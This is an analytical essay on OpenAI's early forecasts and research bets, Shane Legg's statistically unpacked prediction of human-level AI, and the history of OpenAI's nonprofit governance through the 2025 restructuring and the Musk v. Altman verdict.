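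This was a great success by any normal standard. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Zilis told Musk in April 2018 that the bot's sharp improvement was making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. But OpenAI Five had learned only Dota. When the game's makers changed the rules or OpenAI changed the network, engineers had to transfer the old parameters to a new version, a procedure they called "surgery" and performed more than twenty times. The system used over 8,000 times as much compute as the original Transformer paper.

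OpenAI intended the robot hand to move learning from simulation to a physical robot. In June 2017 Sutskever promised that within six months a physical hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese balls. On 20 July, when the hand could solve the cube in simulation, he wrote "Physical robot will do same in September". OpenAI published the result in October 2019, after about 4.7 times as long as the June forecast allowed and about 11 times as long as the July one. The later forecast was less accurate, probably because success in simulation made the physical task look nearly finished.

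OpenAI trained the hand's neural network entirely in simulation. The simulator varied conditions such as the cube's size and weight and the strength of gravity, and widened the range as the network improved, so that the real hand would seem like one more variation. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the network learned how to turn them without dropping the cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that, using a cube with electronic sensors inside, the best version completed a half-length scramble in six of ten trials and the hardest possible scramble in two. With cameras alone, it completed the half-length scramble in two trials and the hardest in none. It could still make several moves wearing a rubber glove or with some fingers tied together. When OpenAI reran an older program that turned a plain block, its average number of successes had fallen from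 18.8 to 4.0, presumably because the equipment and the simulation had changed since the first test.

OpenAI gave up robotics research in October 2020, according to its statement in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. That was three months after its target date for completely solving robotics.

### The turn to language

Wojciech Zaremba, who ran the robotics team, explained the decision in a 2021 podcast interview, *What could make AI conscious?* The team had thought it could "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". He now believed that pre-training gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points". In pre-training, a language model such as GPT-2 learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. To do this well on every subject, it has to pick up grammar, facts and some reasoning. People have already written down a large part of what they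 know, so text provides much of the generality that OpenAI had hoped to get from a simulated world, but there was no comparable store of examples for robots.

Zaremba said that if he were starting a robotics company, he would hire many people to operate robots, record a million movements and train on those. This idea has held up well. According to Salvador, Figure's robots completed 56% of their household trials with a dataset of human behaviour and 9% without it.

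OpenAI had the beginnings of the language route in 2017 but didn't treat it as the main one. That spring its researchers trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Sutskever didn't mention this result in his June and July emails. On 12 June, the same day as his update about self-play, the Transformer paper appeared, as did a paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind on training a system from human preferences. OpenAI later combined these two methods to build ChatGPT. Seven months after the papers appeared, Brockman gave Musk a list of the field's top breakthroughs of the past five years that didn't include the Transformer.

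By December 2018, language had become more than a side project at OpenAI, though it still came after Dota and the robot hand in Altman's update to Musk. Altman reported "fast progress", hoped for short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the next year, and thought the same kind of learning might lead to models that could do hard things. Two months later, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write a passable short story. The good dialogue bot came later with ChatGPT, at a delay ratio of 3.8.

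In *Ten years*, Altman lists the review-reading network and the work on human preferences alongside Dota as the "foundational results" of 2017. He made that judgement with hindsight, since in 2017 the founders wrote to Musk at length about Dota and hardly mentioned the other two. The founders favoured the wrong route, but OpenAI survived the mistake because it also kept a few people working on the right one and moved the money when the results came in. Zaremba recalled that OpenAI started "all sorts of projects" because nobody was clear about what to build.

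### Reinforcement learning returns

OpenAI still learned something useful from Dota. Zaremba said that before the project, people had thought existing reinforcement learning had no chance at such a game, and that the big surprise was that it worked extremely well at sufficient scale. OpenAI later used proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that had trained OpenAI Five, to tune ChatGPT on human ratings.

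A stronger vindication came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Developers train these models by giving a pre-trained language model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem many times, software marks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. As in self-play, the model produces its own practice material and can become better than the people whose text it learned from. Models of this kind got the perfect score at the ICPC and solved the Erdős problem, so reinforcement learning helped achieve two of the items on Sutskever's list.

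It worked because the language model came first. In a game, two beginners can play each other and one of them will win, so they can learn from the start. But a network that writes random symbols will almost never produce a correct proof and earn a reward. Pre-training gets the model to the point where some of its attempts succeed. Sutskever also expected competition to provide the right level of challenge automatically, but there is usually no opponent, so people or other programs have to supply the problems. He was right that machines could teach themselves a great deal by trial and reward, but wrong about their starting point, which had to be a pre-trained language model.

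Zaremba came closer in 2021, when he expected pre-training to come first and "other techniques" to follow. When the interviewer asked for an underrated research topic, he named models that decide how much computing to use on a problem, perhaps through an "inner monologue". He said this three years before o1, but did not predict when such models would arrive.

Reasoning models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can easily check the work, such as programming contests and formal proofs. It is much harder to check automatically whether a robot has folded a shirt well. A robot also can't attempt the task thousands of times an hour except in a simulator, where shirts don't behave quite like real ones.

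## Shane Legg's forecast of human-level AI around 2028

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published a forecast for human-level AI several years before Sutskever's email. On 31 December 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was once again keeping his prediction, a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming nothing like a nuclear war happened. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years.

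The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read the main forecast back to Legg in October 2023 and asked how he had made such an accurate estimate so early (Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*). It was too early to call the forecast accurate, and it still is. But Legg published enough detail to show what he was predicting, and the dates for some of the smaller forecasts he made around the same time have already passed.

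### Working through the distribution

The mode is the most likely date, and the mean is the probability-weighted average of all possible dates. The mean is later here because AGI could take decades longer than expected but couldn't arrive before Legg made the forecast. A log-normal distribution is lopsided in this way. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so AGI is as likely to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecasting group's post, argues that errors in predicted AGI dates should be distributed this way.

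If $m$ is the median wait and $\sigma$ measures the spread, the mode is $m e^{-\sigma^2}$ and the mean is $m e^{\sigma^2/2}$. Dividing the mean by the mode gives $e^{3\sigma^2/2}$, which no longer contains $m$. From the end of 2011 it is 13 years to the start of 2025 and 16 to the start of 2028, so

$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{16}{13} \approx 0.138, \qquad \sigma \approx 0.37, \qquad m = 16\,e^{-0.138/2} \approx 14.9 \text{ years.}$$

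The median therefore falls in early December 2026. The month is too precise to be meaningful, but about half of Legg's probability lay before the end of 2026. Even the most likely year, 2025, had a probability of less than 8%.

Changing the starting year makes almost no difference to the median, which stays about a year before the mean. Whether "2028" means the start or the end of the year matters more. The table shows the effects of both choices, along with Legg's estimates, from a 2011 interview for the discussion site LessWrong, of when human-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

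| Forecast | Spread | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Probability before 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted from the end of 2011 | 0.37 | 2021 | late 2026 | 2036 | 50% |
| Counted from the end of 2009 | 0.35 | 2020 | late 2026 | 2036 | 50% |
| From the end of 2011, with 2025 and 2028 read as year-ends | 0.36 | 2022 | late 2027 | 2037 | 43% |
| LessWrong interview, 2011 | about 0.67 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | not given |

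Legg's interview and blog forecasts are roughly similar in the middle of the range but differ widely at the extremes. In the interview, he gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would come after 2050, while his blog forecast implies about 0.5%. A log-normal curve that matched the interview would have a mode near 2022 and a mean near 2032.

Legg seems to have worked harder on the forecast in his 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, where the two dates first appear. He explained there that he had tried to quantify his beliefs more systematically and had arrived at a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. His numbers are consistent, since the shortest range containing 90% of a log-normal curve starting in 2009 is about 2018 to 2037. The interview's wider range still looks more sensible, given how little anyone knew in 2011.

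### Where the date came from

The 2009 post starts from a chart of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years. Legg expected the trend to reach about $10^{18}$ operations a second by 2020 and $10^{20}$ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would help them search and let them use less efficient designs.

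Legg looked for the algorithms in neuroscience, which he was then studying at University College London. He thought researchers already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. He considered the cortex the hard part, but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce generative models powerful enough to perform its function in an AGI.

Legg's supercomputer forecast was good. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest machine of 2020, reached $0.44 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second on the benchmark he used, and the American Frontier passed $10^{18}$ in May 2022. His forecast was too high by a factor of 2.3, whereas Sutskever's hardware forecast was wrong by a factor of thousands. Legg's forecast about generative models is harder to judge. GPT-2 appeared in 2019, but it was a Transformer, an architecture nobody had invented when Legg listed his candidates.

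Legg gave Patel a fuller argument in 2023. He said he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would make an algorithm that could use a lot of both increasingly valuable, so somebody would probably find one. Better algorithms would then make chips and data more valuable, which would attract more investment. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

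That is a very good description of what happened, but Legg gave it afterwards. The 2009 post includes the argument about computing power but nothing about the growth of data. He may well have believed both all along, but only the argument about computing power can be credited as a forecast.

Any argument of this kind has trouble deriving a date from hardware trends. One common method is to ask when computers will match the brain, but AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* points out that nobody knows which of the brain's activity counts as computation. Published estimates of the brain's computing power run from about $10^{12}$ operations a second to more than $10^{18}$. At the growth rate Legg expected for supercomputers, a hundredfold every ten years, crossing that millionfold range would take 30 years, whereas his entire 90% range for the date spanned 18 years.

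Legg's narrow range had to rest on confidence about algorithms if, as he could reply, hardware would soon be sufficient on most of these estimates, and he had no fifty-year chart for algorithms. Carl Shulman commented under the post that equally able people would give very different dates, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. Shulman mentioned Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who disagreed very strongly, and Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." Legg also said that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar dates, though he admitted this was "quite likely a selection bias".

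### The proto-AGI

Legg expected that by the end of 2019 there would be a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By then separate programs could do most of this, but nobody had combined these abilities in one system. GPT-2 wrote passable text, OpenAI's robot hand turned a cube, and other networks recognised objects and speech.

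DeepMind's Gato came close in May 2022. A single network played video games, captioned images, chatted a little and controlled a robot arm, but it could not process audio and was weak on unfamiliar problems. Counting Gato gives a delay ratio of 1.3. A stricter judge might instead count Gemini Robotics, which in March 2025 added robot control to a model that already handled text, images and sound. That gives a ratio of 1.6.

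Legg forecast that he would see a system like Gato, and he worked at the lab most likely to build one, so its arrival counts as late even if, as his defenders can argue, somebody could have built one in 2019 had they tried. The wait was between a third and two-thirds longer than the eight years he forecast, which is still a respectable result for a forecast about a technology that barely existed.

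Legg was less accurate about how AGI would be developed. In the LessWrong interview, he said AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and transfer its understanding from one to another. OpenAI's founders had similar hopes for self-play, but language models advanced faster than either approach.

### The same number for fifteen years

Legg has a reputation for never changing his forecast. He told TIME in 2023 that he had made it more than two decades earlier, and that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had once thought him "pretty crazy". That October he told Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He gave the same answer in Google DeepMind's December podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) and referred listeners to his 2009 blog. *DeepMind co-founder warns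 that AI capability must not outrun safety* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that he repeated the forecast that September.

Repeating a number from Legg's 2011 forecast in a later year doesn't preserve the forecast, because each year without AGI rules out part of the original distribution and the remaining probability has to be rescaled. If $F(t)$ is the probability Legg originally gave to AGI arriving by time $t$, the updated probability at time $s$, if AGI has not yet arrived, is $\frac{F(t)-F(s)}{1-F(s)}$. The table applies this formula to his restatements, generously reading "by 2028" as by the end of that year.

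| When Legg spoke | His stated probability | What his 2011 forecast implied by then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | 51% |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | 37% |
| September 2026 | 50% by 2028 | 30% |

Legg's 2023 estimate almost exactly matched what his 2011 forecast implied. Since then he has become much more optimistic than that forecast, even though his estimate has stayed at 50%. This is reasonable, because he had seen a great deal of progress by then, but it means his recent figures are new judgements that the 2011 forecast doesn't support.

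### Whether "minimal AGI" is the same event

Legg's recent forecasts are about "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He expects "full AGI", which could do everything human minds can, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. He gave Patel nearly the same definition in 2023 but called it simply "AGI", so his recent forecasts don't rely on an easier definition than he used then.

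The 2011 post doesn't define human-level AI. The phrase in the 2009 version, "roughly human level", fits minimal AGI quite well, since most people don't do exceptional things like writing symphonies. But Legg required even his proto-AGI to have basic control of movement, so he presumably required it of human-level AI too, and minimal AGI is purely cognitive. He said on the DeepMind podcast that robots probably wouldn't be working as plumbers for some time after AI had become very capable at mental work. So the milestone he now forecasts for 2028 is probably somewhat easier than the one he had in mind in 2011. If he meant full AGI all along, his current guesses put it at about 2031 to 2034, a delay ratio of 1.3 to 1.5 against the 2011 median.

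Legg's test for "minimal" AGI is stricter than the name suggests. He would first give a system thousands of tasks with known human scores, and failing any one would disqualify it. A team with full access to its internals would then spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do but it can't. In December 2025 he thought models would still fail at learning a job over time, or at judging which of two cars in a picture is actually larger when one is further away.

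OpenAI's Greg Brockman is more willing to say that AGI has arrived. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", though he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). If Brockman is right, AGI arrived about three months before Legg's 2011 median, which would make the forecast very accurate. Legg himself is sceptical, although he predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did. ifeng reports that he doubted whether Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

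His lab has not settled on one meaning either. Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI, that month. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That sounds closer to full AGI. Legg is one of the institute's directors and its managing editor.

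### How much a hit would prove

Legg joked to Patel that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, when he had only said 50%. He is right that a miss would not prove him wrong. However, his best-known statement also can't show skill, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The 2011 distribution contains more information, but it is still one forecast of one event.

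Many other people have forecast AGI. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. By the time Armstrong and Sotala studied the reliability of AI predictions in 2012, people had been putting AGI 15 to 25 years away for decades. Legg's mean was 16 years away. If somebody makes that prediction every year, somebody will eventually be right, and the people who made it in 1960 or 1985 and were wrong will get less attention.

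A correct forecast would be only weak evidence of forecasting skill. Suppose, for illustration, that one forecaster in ten is skilled, that a skilled forecaster has a 50% chance of naming the right six-year window this far ahead, and that an unskilled one has a 15% chance. A correct forecast then raises the probability that the forecaster is skilled from 10% to 27%. The increase is smaller if unskilled forecasters tend to cluster around the same dates, as they seem to have done.

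Legg's smaller forecasts that can already be scored are better evidence of his judgement. Besides the supercomputers and the proto-AGI, he predicted in *The Teenies*, a blog post about the 2010s, that more groups would start AGI projects, particularly from 2015, and that these would become more mainstream and better funded. One reader replied that this sounded more like a wish. OpenAI launched in 2015. It was partly a reaction to Legg's own lab, but he was right about the timing and the money when very few people would have agreed with him.

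### What others expected

Most AI researchers expected human-level AI much later than Legg did. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording and got almost the same date, 2060. A larger round in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, moved the date 13 years earlier, to 2047.

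These dates aren't directly comparable with Legg's, because a machine that beats every worker at every task at lower cost is well beyond minimal AGI. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites an expert survey in which the median date for automating all human jobs was 2116.

The surveys also had low response rates, 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people in the second round had also answered the first, so the change between rounds is weak evidence of whether individuals changed their minds. The 2022 respondents expected AI to be able to sort unfamiliar objects into classes in 2025, but Asterisk reports that it had done this in 2021, so researchers were apparently not keeping up with their own field. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost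 everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that researchers had remained too cautious and that superforecasters expected even slower progress.

The other founders were closer to Legg. Musk's February 2016 guess about DeepMind, read as a 10% chance by early 2019, is almost the same as the 10% by 2018 that Legg gave LessWrong. It is about four times the probability implied by Legg's blog forecast. In January 2018, Brockman described a case for AGI within ten years, a period that ends in January 2028. He offered it only as a possibility, while Legg's distribution put the probability slightly above 50%. Sutskever's own window was earlier, from 2023 to 2025.

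The founders' agreement on dates in the 2020s is weaker evidence of foresight than it appears. Someone who expected AGI in 2061 had little reason to start a company to build it in 2010 or 2015, so the people running AGI labs were likely to be those who expected it soonest. OpenAI's founders also followed DeepMind's work closely, so their forecasts were not fully independent of DeepMind's.

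## Whether a nonprofit could keep control of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders expected AGI soon enough that they tried to settle in advance who would control it. In his first email to Musk, in May 2015, Altman suggested a structure in which the technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". A month later, in a message in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay, and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook. Altman thought the person running the research team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board".

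As part of the design, researchers would get a competitive salary and shares in startups that Y Combinator backed, so their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build". A researcher who thought a system was too dangerous to release would lose very little by saying so. In November Altman added a rule requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

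Musk had agreed to everything in June, but in November he objected. He wrote that combining startup shares with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", and that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better (a C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders). He didn't elaborate, but the usual argument is that people work hardest for something they own, and a researcher with shares in a few hundred unrelated startups gains nothing extra if the lab succeeds. Altman had intended for researchers to gain nothing extra from the lab's success.

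OpenAI first gave up the separation between overseers and researchers. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz never joined the board, and by November Altman's plan gave a seat to Sutskever, who directed the research. In March 2019 three of the eight directors worked for the company. The pay rule lasted longer, but it made hiring and keeping staff difficult. In early 2016 Brockman was trying to hire a researcher whom Facebook paid $800,000 a year, and two years later he told Musk that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only on comp". Musk was right that the arrangement would be hard to sustain. OpenAI dropped the pay rule in 2019, when it gave its employees a stake in the company they were building.

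### The 2017 fight over control

By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all thought that a nonprofit had been the right choice at first but might no longer be. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied that OpenAI's path "must be" a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit for research and hardware from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)".

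OpenAI announced its for-profit in March 2019, ten weeks after the end of 2018, so that step was only slightly late. The government project hasn't happened, but the plan gave no date for it, so that step can't be scored. The plan left the nonprofit in charge for only about two years. At least one founder expected to eventually hand AGI to a government, and told Musk so in a three-line list.

The founders spent the next two months negotiating over the company. According to Brockman, Musk was fairly firm that he should own between 50% and 60% of it. Zilis, who was passing messages between them, reported that Brockman and Sutskever's one nonnegotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk being in charge for two or three years if he then had to share power.

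On 13 September Musk offered terms that seemed to meet this demand but would have let him keep his majority for as long as he liked. He would appoint four directors, and the other three founders would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to twelve or sixteen people, leaving his four seats as a third or a quarter of it. He may well have meant to let the board grow, but adding a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. Any two could therefore block a new member, and Musk would have four.

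A week later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They didn't accuse him of planning this, but they thought he might find it hard to give up control later. He had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, yet he had insisted on being chief executive while saying that he hated the job. They argued that if they feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also questioned why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

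They also admitted letting "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They hadn't pushed on control because they thought their equity was good enough. This is the best evidence in the correspondence for Altman's original pay rule. Two people who took AGI more seriously than almost anyone had let the prospect of shares that didn't exist yet distract them from who would control it.

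Musk ended the talks nine minutes after Sutskever and Brockman sent their email. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for another eighteen months. Sutskever and Brockman had prevented the outcome they feared most. But they had also told Musk that the nonprofit worked because Altman was a "genuine counterbalance" to him, and after Musk left the board in February 2018, nobody of similar standing was there to counterbalance Altman.

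In the email, the two researchers disagreed with Musk on a point that turned out to matter a great deal. He had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they thought that once OpenAI was on track to AGI, the company would be "much more important than any individual".

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, and Altman looked for a way to raise it from investors without giving them control. In March 2018 he was considering an investment with returns capped at 50 times the amount invested. A year later OpenAI set the cap for its first investors at 100 times and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so those investors could collect about $10 billion before reaching the cap. The cap would make no difference if OpenAI had only ordinary success. OpenAI designed it for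 AGI, which it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe its investors and staff, and the nonprofit would own the excess.

Other rules protected the authority of the nonprofit's board, which controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements stating that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own part of the company, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

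The rules stopped investors from outvoting the board, but OpenAI still depended on those investors for its next round of funding. Employees also now had a financial stake that would lose its value if the board ever used its strongest powers.

In October 2022, Musk complained about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it a "bait and switch". Altman replied that the founders had seen "no alternative to a structure change", given the capital they needed. He reminded Musk that OpenAI had offered him equity at the time, which he hadn't wanted.

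### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman, stating publicly that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had earlier raised concerns about Altman's honesty and his handling of safety and commercial pressure. Brockman resigned the day Altman was dismissed. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep a seat.

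The directors had the legal right to fire Altman. Neither Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, nor any other investor had a vote. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. If the staff had left, the board would have been left with OpenAI's name, some contracts and models that Microsoft already had a licence to use.

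Musk had been right about employees' power to leave. The company may have been more important than any one employee, as Sutskever and Brockman had argued, but it could not survive if nearly all of them left at once. Sutskever signed the employees' letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Hassabis had used a weaker form of the same threat when he tried to get DeepMind out of Google's control.

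Money was probably one reason the employees were so united. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the sale would have collapsed along with the company. Under Altman's 2015 pay rule, they would have owned pieces of other startups and had much less to lose. But many of them also liked Altman, and the directors never gave them a specific reason for the dismissal, so they might have rebelled anyway. The board's legal authority wasn't enough in this case, but a board that had prepared its case and talked to Microsoft first might have won, so one badly handled dismissal doesn't prove that a nonprofit board can never control a company like OpenAI.

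The rule about board consent already had a simpler problem, because directors can't judge whether it applies to a product they hear about only after its release. Toner later said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. On a fair reading of the rule, Altman may not have needed their consent for that launch, since ChatGPT posed little danger to humanity.

### The plan to convert, and the attorneys general

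In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. It said that investors now wanted ordinary shares and "less structural bespokeness", and complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. In 2019 OpenAI had presented putting the mission ahead of investors as a safeguard. Under the new plan a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Musk had suggested a similar structure, a company with a parallel nonprofit, nine years earlier, but by then he was suing to stop OpenAI's plan.

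OpenAI partly backed down in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. The nonprofit would keep control, but the profit caps would be removed. After OpenAI accepted twenty conditions, the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the final version, which took effect on 28 October 2025. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the conversion, compares the three structures. The table gives the main differences.

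| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and can stop a release on safety grounds |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special role for the nonprofit |
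| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

After the change, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned about 47%. New investment has since reduced the foundation's share to about 22.5%.

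Under the most important condition, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it narrows the foundation's rights, and make senior executives available for quarterly meetings with the attorneys general's offices.

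The committee's power is close to the consent rule that Altman proposed in November 2015, and in some ways stronger, because state attorneys general can now enforce it. They have this authority only because the founders chose a nonprofit. Attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court when directors neglect a charitable purpose, but in an ordinary company only the shareholders could have objected. The founders planned to rely on choosing good directors, and none of them mentions this legal protection in the published emails. They had apparently never thought about it, but it saved part of their design after the directors failed.

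OpenAI had promised the public any profits beyond a fixed limit, but the attorneys general did not preserve that cap, and the commitment counts as withdrawn. In exchange, the foundation got a much larger ordinary stake and a warrant, which gives it the right to receive additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Whether this was a good trade depends on how large AGI profits turn out to be, the number of shares in the warrant, and the exact terms of the old caps. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the last two.

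### The end of the AGI clause

OpenAI had also planned for the arrival of AGI, which its 2019 structure reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft could pay for the research and sell the technology that came before AGI, but its licence did not cover AGI itself, and the nonprofit could decide not to sell AGI at all.

This gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposing interests in how AGI was defined, with billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI could have freed itself from Microsoft, its largest investor, by declaring that AGI existed, so Microsoft needed a definition that would prevent this. In 2023 they reportedly agreed to define AGI as systems able to earn $100 billion in profits. This definition has little to do with the Charter's, and OpenAI, which was losing billions a year, was far from meeting it.

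The October 2025 agreement weakened the clause further. A panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirmed one. In April 2026 the companies dropped the clause. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" five months later, his words had no effect on Microsoft's rights, though under the original clause they might have led to a legal dispute between the companies.

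OpenAI therefore withdrew this commitment before it could be tested. Not For Private Gain called the loss "poignant", but admitted that governance of AGI by a nonprofit might be hard to reconcile with selling shares to the public. The clause was probably unworkable anyway, because the decision depended on a word that nobody had defined precisely and would have come when the technology was most valuable to the people arguing about it. DeepMind's founders had made much the same mistake when they gave their ethics board authority over AGI whenever it appeared.

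### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit could have decided whether the changes were lawful. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had taken the $38 million he donated to a charity and used it to build an $800 billion business. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo also questioned Brockman about his early journal, in which Brockman had called forming a company without Musk "morally bankrupt".

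Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and sued only after he had started a competitor. The 2017 emails support most of this. They show that Musk was happy to have a for-profit as long as he controlled it, which makes him an awkward defender of the nonprofit. But his motives don't settle the legal question, because if the founders did promise donors and the public that OpenAI would be a charity, Musk was not the only person they had an obligation to.

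The jury never reached the question. Musk had to bring his main claim within three years, and he filed the federal case in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he had filed too late, since his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit began in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, by his account, removed the profit caps. His own emails don't support this argument. In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft of the announcement describing the new company, and five days later Musk asked only that Altman state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the company.

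On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, told reporters that the decision was "substantive" and that OpenAI is a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". The jury made no finding on whether that description is accurate or whether Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The verdict left open two questions that the court would otherwise have had to decide: whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, and then whether the restructuring violated it (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

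Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because the outcome set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His chances look poor because appeal courts seldom overturn a finding of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for this one that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Even if he won the appeal, he would probably get only another chance to argue the merits. He had asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust.

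### Whether the foundation still controls OpenAI

In its defence, OpenAI argues that frontier AI turned out to cost far more than donors would have given, so a nonprofit that refused investors would have kept full control of a lab that no longer mattered. By accepting investment, OpenAI turned $137 million in cash donations into one of the richest charities in history. The foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), or roughly 1,200 times what the donors gave. The foundation also alone appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them, and its committee can stop a release.

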